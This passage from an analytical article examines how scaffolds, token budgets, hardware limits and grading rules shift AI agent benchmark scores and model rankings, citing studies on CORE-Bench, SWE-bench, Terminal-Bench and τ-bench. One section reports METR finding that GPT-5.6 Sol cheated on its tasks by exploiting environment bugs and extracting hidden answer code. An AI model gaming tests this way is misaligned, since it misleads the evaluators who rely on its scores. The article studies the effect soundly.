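A comparison on CORE-Bench, also using Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, had a very different outcome. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models on a range of agent benchmarks, first reported a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. After three days of checks, the team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, with a final score of 95%.

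Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% for two reasons. Switching the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised it to 78% under the original grading, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The team read the model's answers on eight tasks, marked them all correct, and removed a ninth task that had become impossible because its dataset had gone offline. Some of the eight had been marked wrong over tiny rounding differences, and others had instructions that allowed more than one valid reading. These errors mattered little when the best agents scored around 20%, and became visible only when an agent could solve nearly everything else. The team corrected the grades for Claude Code, but some of CORE-Agent's failures might also have turned out to be correct answers. The fair comparison between the scaffolds is therefore 42% against 78%, since both scores use the original grading.

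Under the original grading, the same switch from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost ten points from 51%. The team was unsure why. They hypothesized that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

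Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models. For most benchmarks, the leaderboard has results from a specialised scaffold and from the HAL generalist, a general-purpose scaffold. Switching from the generalist to a specialised scaffold usually raised accuracy, and in the most extreme cases it cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about a hundredfold. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run, but on GAIA the switch helped some models and hurt others. Switching also changed the ranking of the models substantially on most benchmarks.

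To compare how much scaffolds and models matter, Gundlach and colleagues predicted each result, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. These two factors explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because stronger models tend to cost more, and the cost term may already have absorbed part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that many of their results depend on using the HAL generalist as the baseline. If they had started from a scaffold without any tools, almost every alternative would have looked impressive.

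### Models trained on one scaffold

A model can do badly in one scaffold because its developers trained it in another. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four fine-tuned open models and their two base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The four scaffolds were OpenHands, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. The SWE-Lego and Nebius models were trained on transcripts of agents working in OpenHands, while the other two fine-tuned models had different training data.

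| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 50.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |

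Every fine-tuned model did much worse in at least one other scaffold than in OpenHands. The base models varied by fewer percentage points, so Thangarajah and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had caused the divergence. But the base models had low scores, which left them less room to fall. In log-odds, the base Qwen3-32B varied more between its best and worst scaffolds (1.5) than the fine-tuned SERA-32B did (1.2). Some of the fine-tuned models' apparent drop may also arise because their OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other scaffolds themselves.

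The Nebius model better supports their conclusion. Measured in log-odds, fine-tuning raised its score over the base model's by 1.1 in OpenHands and 0.8 in Claude Code, but by only about 0.4 in OpenCode and 0.5 in mini-swe-agent. Most of the gain carried over to Claude Code, but less than half carried over to the other two new scaffolds.

SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, the lowest score of any fine-tuned model, because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode could not read. In most attempts, the scaffold therefore carried out no actions. The score is a real result for anyone who installs that combination, but it is almost no evidence of the model's programming ability. Software that translated the commands might recover much of the loss.

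Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the remaining drops come from planning habits. Each scaffold divides up the work and switches from exploring to editing in its own way, and a model trained in one may not fit another. When they asked two of the models to write a plan first, scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by about two points, much less than most of the drops. Plans from stronger models helped more, but those plans also contain a better understanding of the problem, so we can't conclude from the larger gains that planning habits caused the drops.

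DeepSeek reports much steadier results for a newer and far larger model. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company changed only the scaffold and kept the model, tasks and sampling settings fixed. DeepSWE contains software engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
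| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |

The spread is 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench, or 0.4 and 0.6 in log-odds. Thangarajah and colleagues' fine-tuned models varied by at least twice as much, but a difference of nine points still matters when models score close together. DeepSeek's main comparison with other companies' models uses the best figure from each column, and the 74.2% on DeepSWE puts V4.1-Flash narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5. Its score with Codex would have put it behind Kimi K3, which has 67.5% in the same comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this ambiguity by reporting Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent tool.

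DeepSeek attributes V4.1-Flash's steadiness to the variety of environments and tool formats in its training data. That is plausible, but the company did not compare the model with a version trained in a single scaffold. Variety alone did not keep Nex-N1's score steady. Its developers also trained it on a mixture of formats, but its score fell from 50.5% to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

### Tokens, time and machines

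A larger budget usually raises scores, but with diminishing returns. Raising V4.1-Flash's reasoning-effort setting from 25 to its maximum of 100 increased the model's score from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench, while the model wrote about two and a half times as much text. DeepSeek found that settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy of the maximum with less than half the tokens. So a score measured with a small budget may greatly underestimate how well the model performs for a user with a larger one, while doubling a budget near the top of the range may change the score little. METR's result from quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 fits this pattern.

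The value of a scaffold can also depend on the budget. DeepSeek compared a single agent with a team, in which a lead agent delegates work to others, on a set of programming tasks called ProgramBench. With a deadline of one hour, the team completed 13.6% of the attempts and the single agent 12.8%. With eight hours the figures were 30.0% and 20.4%. A tester who allowed an hour would have found almost no benefit from teamwork. (The results are preliminary, and DeepSeek chose the best configuration of each kind after seeing the scores.)

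The same budget can restrict one model more than another. According to the Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the limits on time and output length, even though the maintainers had allowed eight hours per task so that leading models would rarely or never run out of time. Raising the output limit might therefore improve Sonnet 5's score but not Opus 5's.

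The computer an agent works on also affects its score, because the agent installs software and runs programs on it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with one Claude model and one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In the strictest of six configurations, the system shut down the agent's virtual computer as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount. The model scored six percentage points higher in the most generous configuration, which had no limit.

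Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of attempts that ended in a technical failure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, technical failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so the model must have been solving tasks it could not solve before. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and succeed with or without the extra memory. A memory limit therefore favours some ways of working over others, and can affect how models compare as well as their scores.

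The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard leads of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

Some score differences of a few points are due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A tester who tries a new scaffold once and gains three points can't tell from that result whether the scaffold helped.

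### The scoring rule

Grading errors like those on CORE-Bench are common in agent benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including unclear instructions and faulty checks. Fixing these raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.96). Such corrections affect claims about a model's score much more than claims about which model is better.

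The scoring rule also has to cover cheating, and for one recent model this decision outweighed everything else. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

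| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The way METR calculates the time horizon explains why the figures differ so much. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.5, and the model solves 70% of four-hour tasks. Its log-odds at four hours are 0.85, so the curve reaches 50% after 1.7 doublings, at about 13 hours. If a new scoring rule raises the 70% to 90%, the log-odds become 2.2 and the curve reaches 50% after 4.4 doublings, at about 84 hours. An increase of 20 percentage points has multiplied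 the horizon by more than six. METR also has few long tasks to fit the curve to, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

None of the three rules gives a satisfactory measure of capability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes the data from several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, changing the scaffold could change the time horizon even if the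 model's programming ability stayed the same.

### Why some studies find large effects and others find none

The studies of Opus 4.5 most likely conflict because they compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures. Its preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better with Triframe. METR therefore compared Claude Code and Codex with the better of its two scaffolds for each model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had used CORE-Agent for every model to make the comparison between models fair, but CORE-Agent was a poor choice for Opus 4.5. This explanation fits the evidence, but the two studies also used different tasks. Running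 Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with METR's ReAct scaffold would help separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the tasks. If it scored near 78%, the problem would probably be CORE-Agent; if it scored near 42%, Claude Code would probably have a real advantage on tasks of that kind.

Large effects also tend to appear when one of the scaffolds lacks something the task requires. The missing element was the model's earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 and memory in Anthropic's experiment. In the GAIA study, the gap for Opus 4.7 was 14 to 28 points between scaffolds with different tools but only one to four between scaffolds with the same tools. If this pattern holds, a tester should expect a large change from supplying a missing tool and a small one from rearranging a scaffold that already works. But Haiku's score on GAIA changed by 20 points, and Gemini's by 11, between scaffolds with identical tools.

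The idea that companies gain an advantage by training models in their own scaffolds is still conjecture. The Nebius model shows that the benefits of training can be partly specific to a scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two together, but they say their data can't show this. The CORE-Bench results are ambiguous, because Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points from Claude Code, although it predates the 4.5 models that the leaderboard team suspected were tuned for it. And if training had made Opus 4.5 much better in Claude Code than elsewhere, METR should probably have seen some sign of it.

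It is also unclear whether stronger models need less help from a scaffold. DeepSeek's model did best on both benchmarks in the two simplest scaffolds, mini-SWE and the Minimal harness. Most of the much smaller models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested, however, scored lowest in mini-swe-agent. This would fit the idea that elaborate instructions help weak models and hinder strong ones. Opus 4.7 seems to contradict that idea, since it gained a lot from the planner scaffolds on GAIA. But Starace had switched reasoning off, and an explicit planning step may have replaced some of the thinking the model would otherwise have done. If so, the benefit should shrink when the experiment is rerun with reasoning on and equal tools.

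## Do rankings of models hold when the scaffold changes?

Most leaderboards test a model in only one or two scaffolds, and readers use the rankings to choose a model for their own software. This works if a new scaffold raises or lowers every model's results by about the same amount, but rankings don't always hold. On the harder GAIA questions in Starace's study, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in two scaffolds and lost to it in the third. Gundlach and colleagues saw rankings change substantially on most of the benchmarks they analysed.

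Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the scaffold affects model rankings. Hardy and colleagues conclude that on some agent benchmarks the ranking depends heavily on the scaffold. Ndzomga, in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, even though score predictions get much worse. Both studies used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but to answer different questions.

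### Splitting results into their parts

Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, a method that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the topic and the examiner. The method estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each, and predicts how much more reliable the marks would be with more topics or examiners. In an agent test, models correspond to students, tasks to topics, and scaffolds to examiners.

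Suppose three models run in two scaffolds and get these results, in log-odds:

| Model | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Results are 1.0 higher on average in Scaffold 2. If every model had gained 1.0, A would still lead B by 0.8. But A gained 0.6 and B gained 1.6, so B overtook A. The interaction between a model and a scaffold is their result minus the model's average and the scaffold's average, plus the overall average. For B in Scaffold 2 it is 1.8 − 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.3, and for A it is −0.2.

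Scores also vary with the task. Some tasks are harder for every model, which doesn't affect the ranking as long as all models attempt the same tasks. But a model may also be unusually good at particular tasks, so the choice of tasks can affect the ranking.

For each part, the tester estimates the variance, or how widely its values spread around their average. In a ranking, the variance between models is the signal, and the variance from interactions that involve models is noise. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate these variances from a complete table, but real leaderboards have many empty cells, so Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the individual passes and failures. This gives a range of plausible values for each variance.

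### The reliability of a ranking

From these variances, Hardy and colleagues calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models. For a test with nᵢ tasks and nₐ scaffolds, with every model attempting every task in every scaffold, the formula is

reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/nᵢ + V(MS)/nₐ + V(R)/(nᵢ × nₐ)]

V(M) is the variance between models, V(MT) is the variance of the interaction between models and tasks, and V(MS) is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds. V(R) is the residual, the variance due to chance in a single pass or failure, which is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured results and the average results they would get over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

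Take variances of 1 for models, 0.5 for the model–scaffold interaction, 1 for the model–task interaction and 3.29 for the residual. (With a variance of 1, a model one standard deviation above the average solves 73% of the tasks that an average model solves half the time.) A test with 100 tasks and one scaffold then has a reliability of

1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033) = 0.65

With three scaffolds, the 0.5 shrinks to 0.167 and the reliability rises to 0.84. Adding tasks instead helps very little, because with one scaffold, even an unlimited number of tasks eliminates only the two terms that contain nᵢ. The 0.5 remains, so the reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67.

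A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spread it over several scaffolds. In this example, running 33 tasks in each of three scaffolds takes 99 runs per model and gives a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for 100 runs in a single scaffold.

If abilities and errors are both normally distributed, a test with a reliability of 0.65 puts about 80% of pairs of models in the right order, and one with a reliability of 0.84 about 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

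The same data can support one claim well and another badly. To show this, the example needs three more variances: 4 for the difficulty of tasks, 0.5 for scaffolds, and 1 for the interaction between tasks and scaffolds. With 100 tasks and one scaffold, the reliabilities for four different claims are:

| Claim | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B across scaffolds | 0.65 |
| Model A's success rate would be about the same across scaffolds | 0.48 |
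| Model A in this scaffold is better than model B in that one | 0.97 |
| Model A in this scaffold would have about the same success rate on new tasks | 0.96 |

The last two claims are about systems, so the test should measure a scaffold's strengths and its fit with a particular model. The only remaining noise comes from which tasks were chosen, and using 100 tasks removes most of it. The second claim is the weakest because shifts shared by all the models also count as errors in a score.

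### Results on nine agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to almost 30,000 passes and failures from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data cover 54 models, counting each level of reasoning effort separately, and 13 scaffolds. The table gives the central estimates:

| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models | Ranking of models, unlimited tasks |
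|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

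All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. For rankings of models, the range is 0.148 to 0.841. The reliability of 0.148 is for Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, and corresponds to ranking about 63% of pairs of models in the right order. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.1 on any benchmark.

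Hardy and colleagues' reliability figures for models appear to describe a ranking made in a single scaffold. The variances they publish for SciCode give a reliability of about 0.77 with one scaffold, close to their estimate, and about 0.90 with three. By the same formula, testing every model in three scaffolds would raise GAIA's reliability from 0.32 to nearly 0.6.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate the correlation to expect between models' results in one scaffold and their results in another on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Under the bell-curve assumption, a pair of models would rank in the same order in both scaffolds 55% of the time on Online-Mind2Web, hardly better than chance, and 82% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard.

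These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to fairly substantial. For CORE-Bench Hard, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, so the results are weak evidence about scaffolds in general.

Many models also ran in only one of the scaffolds. On the leaderboard for USACO, a set of programming competition problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 did. The estimates for these two benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. Online-Mind2Web has better coverage, with ten of its 13 models in both scaffolds. Its result is decent evidence about those two scaffolds but weak evidence about any other scaffold.

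Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the models in the earlier example were half as far apart, the variance between them would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the reliability with 100 tasks and one scaffold would fall from 0.65 to 0.32. Hardy and colleagues point out that today's leading models are close together, which lowers reliability however good the benchmark is.

The 34 models on CORE-Bench Hard vary widely in ability, and they rank in mostly the same order under different scaffolds. But when the leaderboard team moved four Claude models from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, Opus 4.1 went from first of the four to last and Opus 4.5 from third to first. The high average of 0.852 therefore understates the difficulty for a buyer choosing among a few leading models.

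Scaffolds also affect which tasks get solved. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same total score but succeed on different tasks, which matters to a company that cares about one kind of task.

### Combining benchmarks

A ranking based on several benchmarks should change less with the scaffold than a ranking based on one. Hardy and colleagues analysed all nine benchmarks together and estimated a variance of about 0.6 between models, about 0.1 for how well a model fits a scaffold in general, and about 0.3 for how well it fits that scaffold on a particular benchmark. Most of the interaction between model and scaffold therefore seems to be specific to a benchmark, so it tends to average out over several. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability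 rises from 0.44 for a single benchmark to 0.75 for nine.

The evidence for this split is limited because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Only the other two, which appear on several, let us distinguish the general fit from the benchmark-specific fit.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of the models' abilities against rankings from four outside benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons cover only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically significant on any single benchmark.

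In a separate analysis, absolute percentage scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and their reliability was close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard's data can't support reliable claims about a model's score independent of its scaffold, such as whether that score exceeds a fixed threshold.

### Ranking new systems on fewer tasks

A full run of one system on a leaderboard benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars or more, so Ndzomga asked whether a smaller set of tasks would produce the same ranking. He used seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had results for 101 systems in 23 scaffolds.

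He recommends keeping only the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts. A task that every system solves, or that none solves, doesn't help distinguish between them. For a task with pass rate p, the information about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.09 at 90%. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. It failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were in that range.

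To test the effect of changing the scaffold, Ndzomga set aside all the systems that used one scaffold. He chose the tasks using the results of the remaining systems, and fitted a regression on those systems to predict a system's score on the whole benchmark from its results on the chosen tasks. He then used the regression to predict the scores of the systems he had set aside, and compared the predictions with their actual scores. He repeated this for each scaffold, and also tried other ways of dividing the systems.

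The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, and R², which measures how accurate the predicted scores are. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting the average score for every system.

| Systems set aside | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, same scaffold as the rest | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One at a time, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.90 |
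| All systems with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Systems that arrived later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

When the scaffold was new, R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65, but rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. A shortened test might be easier in one scaffold than in another, in which case the regression would overestimate every system's score but still rank the systems correctly.

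These figures are somewhat better than typical because they come from the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods tested, the rank correlation under a new scaffold was 0.87 and R² was 0.50.

The full score includes the chosen tasks. On GAIA the rule kept 82 of 165 tasks, so about half of the score being predicted was already known. Even if systems' results on the two halves were unrelated, their results on one half would correlate at about 0.7 with their total scores. A correlation of 0.9 is still good, but it should be compared with 0.7 rather than zero.

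A change of scaffold can't be the only reason that score predictions got worse, because R² was lowest for random groups of systems, where Ndzomga had not held back any scaffold on purpose. The small size of these groups may partly explain the low R². The leaderboard's benchmarks had 13 to 38 systems each, so a random fifth is only three to eight systems, and R² is erratic in groups of that size.

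### Why the two studies need not conflict

The results appear to conflict most on Online-Mind2Web. Hardy and colleagues estimate a correlation of only 0.151 between its two scaffolds. With a new scaffold on the same benchmark, Ndzomga's rule reached a rank correlation of 0.909.

Ndzomga carried over only the choice of tasks and the regression weights from the old scaffolds. The new systems' results came from runs in the new scaffold. He compared each system's result on about 95 tasks with its result on all 300, using the same scaffold for both. Hardy and colleagues instead compared a model's results in one scaffold with its results in another.

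Suppose a company uses SeeAct, one of the two scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web, and wants to choose among ten models. The leaderboard has results for all ten in browser-use, the other scaffold. Ndzomga's finding suggests that the company can run the ten models in SeeAct on a third of the tasks and get nearly the same ranking as from the full benchmark. It doesn't show that the company can rely on the browser-use ranking instead, and Hardy and colleagues' estimate suggests that doing so would be risky.

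The two studies agree that a ranking of systems largely survives a change of tasks, which is mainly what Ndzomga tests. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of such a ranking on Online-Mind2Web at 0.974. They also ranked the models using only 15 random tasks from each of the nine benchmarks, and this ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks. Ndzomga advises against using his short tests for claims about absolute capability.

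In an appendix on theory, however, he argues more broadly that a model's results in old scaffolds should also predict its rank in a new one. He reasons that a scaffold can rarely help a weak model enough to overtake a much stronger one, and that most scaffolds do not favour particular models. The first point is plausible for models that are far apart in ability, and the wide range of models on CORE-Bench Hard fits it. But his experiment doesn't test the argument, because he didn't use any model's rank in one scaffold to predict its rank in another.

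### A small comparison on τ-bench

A more direct experiment is to run a few models in several scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, did this with τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations. They gave three models 15 retail tasks in each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, with one attempt per task. The table shows how many tasks each model solved:

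| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The ranking of the models changed with the scaffold. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the Act scaffold but came last in ReAct, where its success rate was 27 percentage points lower than in the tool-calling scaffold.

Chance could easily explain the changes in order, because there were so few tasks. GPT-4o was one task behind Haiku in ReAct and one task ahead of it in Act. When Zhang and colleagues repeated Sonnet's run in the tool-calling scaffold with identical settings, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was not statistically significant for any of the three models, and Zhang and colleagues present the figures only as estimates.

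All three models did worst in ReAct, which is the most consistent pattern in the results. Because all three share this effect, it is better evidence that the scaffold changes scores than that it changes rankings.

### Scaffolds that hide differences between models

A scaffold can also make a ranking useless without reversing it, by handling the parts of the task that separate good models from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues found this in their benchmark, ComtradeBench, where the agent has to download trade records from a simulated service that returns errors and duplicate rows, clean the data and submit it. The original scaffold used ordinary software to retry failed requests, remove the duplicates and submit the result. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

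Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models on one of the tasks, first in the original scaffold and then in a minimal one that left all these steps to the model. They scored each submission from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the true records. In the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical, correct files. In the minimal one, four models still averaged 1.0, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

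The scores in the minimal scaffold partly depend on writing out and submitting every record (GPT-4o mini never submitted anything), so they don't measure only how well the models handle errors and duplicates. Each model also had only five runs. But the result shows how a tie can mislead. Someone who saw seven equal scores in the original scaffold might choose the cheapest model, then find that it fails in software that gives it less help.

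## How can a score be predicted for a setting that was never tested?

A company may know how a model performs in several public scaffolds, and how other models perform in the company's own software, but have no result for that model in that software. To predict one, it has to assume that something measured elsewhere stays the same. It might assume that a scaffold raises every model's score by the same amount, that general ability determines test scores, or that success rates on each type of task don't change. A newer method assumes that the way a model solves easy tasks predicts how well it will do on hard ones. The accuracy of the predictions depends on these assumptions, which are known to fail in some cases.

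### Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's effect

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give every model and every scaffold a number and add the two:

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

Here θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's contribution and βⱼ is the difficulty of task j. The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. (PromptEval uses the same kind of formula for prompt templates.) The formula has no term for how well a model suits a scaffold, so it assumes that a given scaffold adds the same amount to every model's log-odds of success.

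Suppose model B solves 30% of a set of equally hard tasks in scaffold 1 and 49% in scaffold 2. In log-odds these are −0.85 and −0.05, so scaffold 2 is worth 0.8 more. Model A has only run in scaffold 1. Adding 0.8 to its log-odds predicts its result in scaffold 2:

| Model A in scaffold 1 | Predicted in scaffold 2 |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 10% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% |

The prediction will be too high if scaffold 2 suits A worse than it suits B. With an interaction of −1.2, a model that solved 60% of the tasks in scaffold 1 would drop to 50% in scaffold 2 instead of rising to 77%.

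Hardy and colleagues' joint analysis of nine benchmarks gives an idea of how often this happens. Their two variances for the fit between model and scaffold add up to about 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.63. If a tester has estimated the abilities of A and of scaffold 2 from many other runs, only the fit between those two remains unknown, and one standard deviation either way turns the prediction of 77% into a range of 64% to 86%. With just one comparison model and one earlier scaffold, as in the example, the unknown fits of all four combinations affect the prediction, and the range widens to between 49% and 92%.

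The results that Thangarajah and colleagues published for small open models allow a rough check. The base model Qwen3-32B shows how much each scaffold helps or hurts relative to OpenHands. Adding these differences to the 52.6% that the fine-tuned SWE-Lego model scored in OpenHands gives the following predictions:

| Scaffold | Predicted for SWE-Lego | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 45% | 44.2% |
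| mini-swe-agent | 19% | 37.6% |
| OpenCode | 38% | 8.4% |

The prediction is almost exact for Claude Code, far too low for mini-swe-agent and far too high for OpenCode, which could not parse the format of SWE-Lego's commands. This is a hard test because it relies on a single comparison model and applies the shift to the total score, when strictly it should be applied to each task. Still, a tester could not have known from the earlier data which of the three predictions to trust.

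### How well the additive method does on leaderboards

Ge and colleagues had far more data, collected from four public leaderboards of programming tasks. The same combination of model and scaffold rarely appears on more than one of these leaderboards, but many individual models and scaffolds do. For their main test of new combinations, they hid the results of some agents and predicted them from the results of other agents that used the same model or the same scaffold.

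The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive method reached 0.930. A baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task reached 0.852, and a model fitted to all the data, including the hidden results, reached 0.949. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding figures were 0.923, 0.839 and 0.935.

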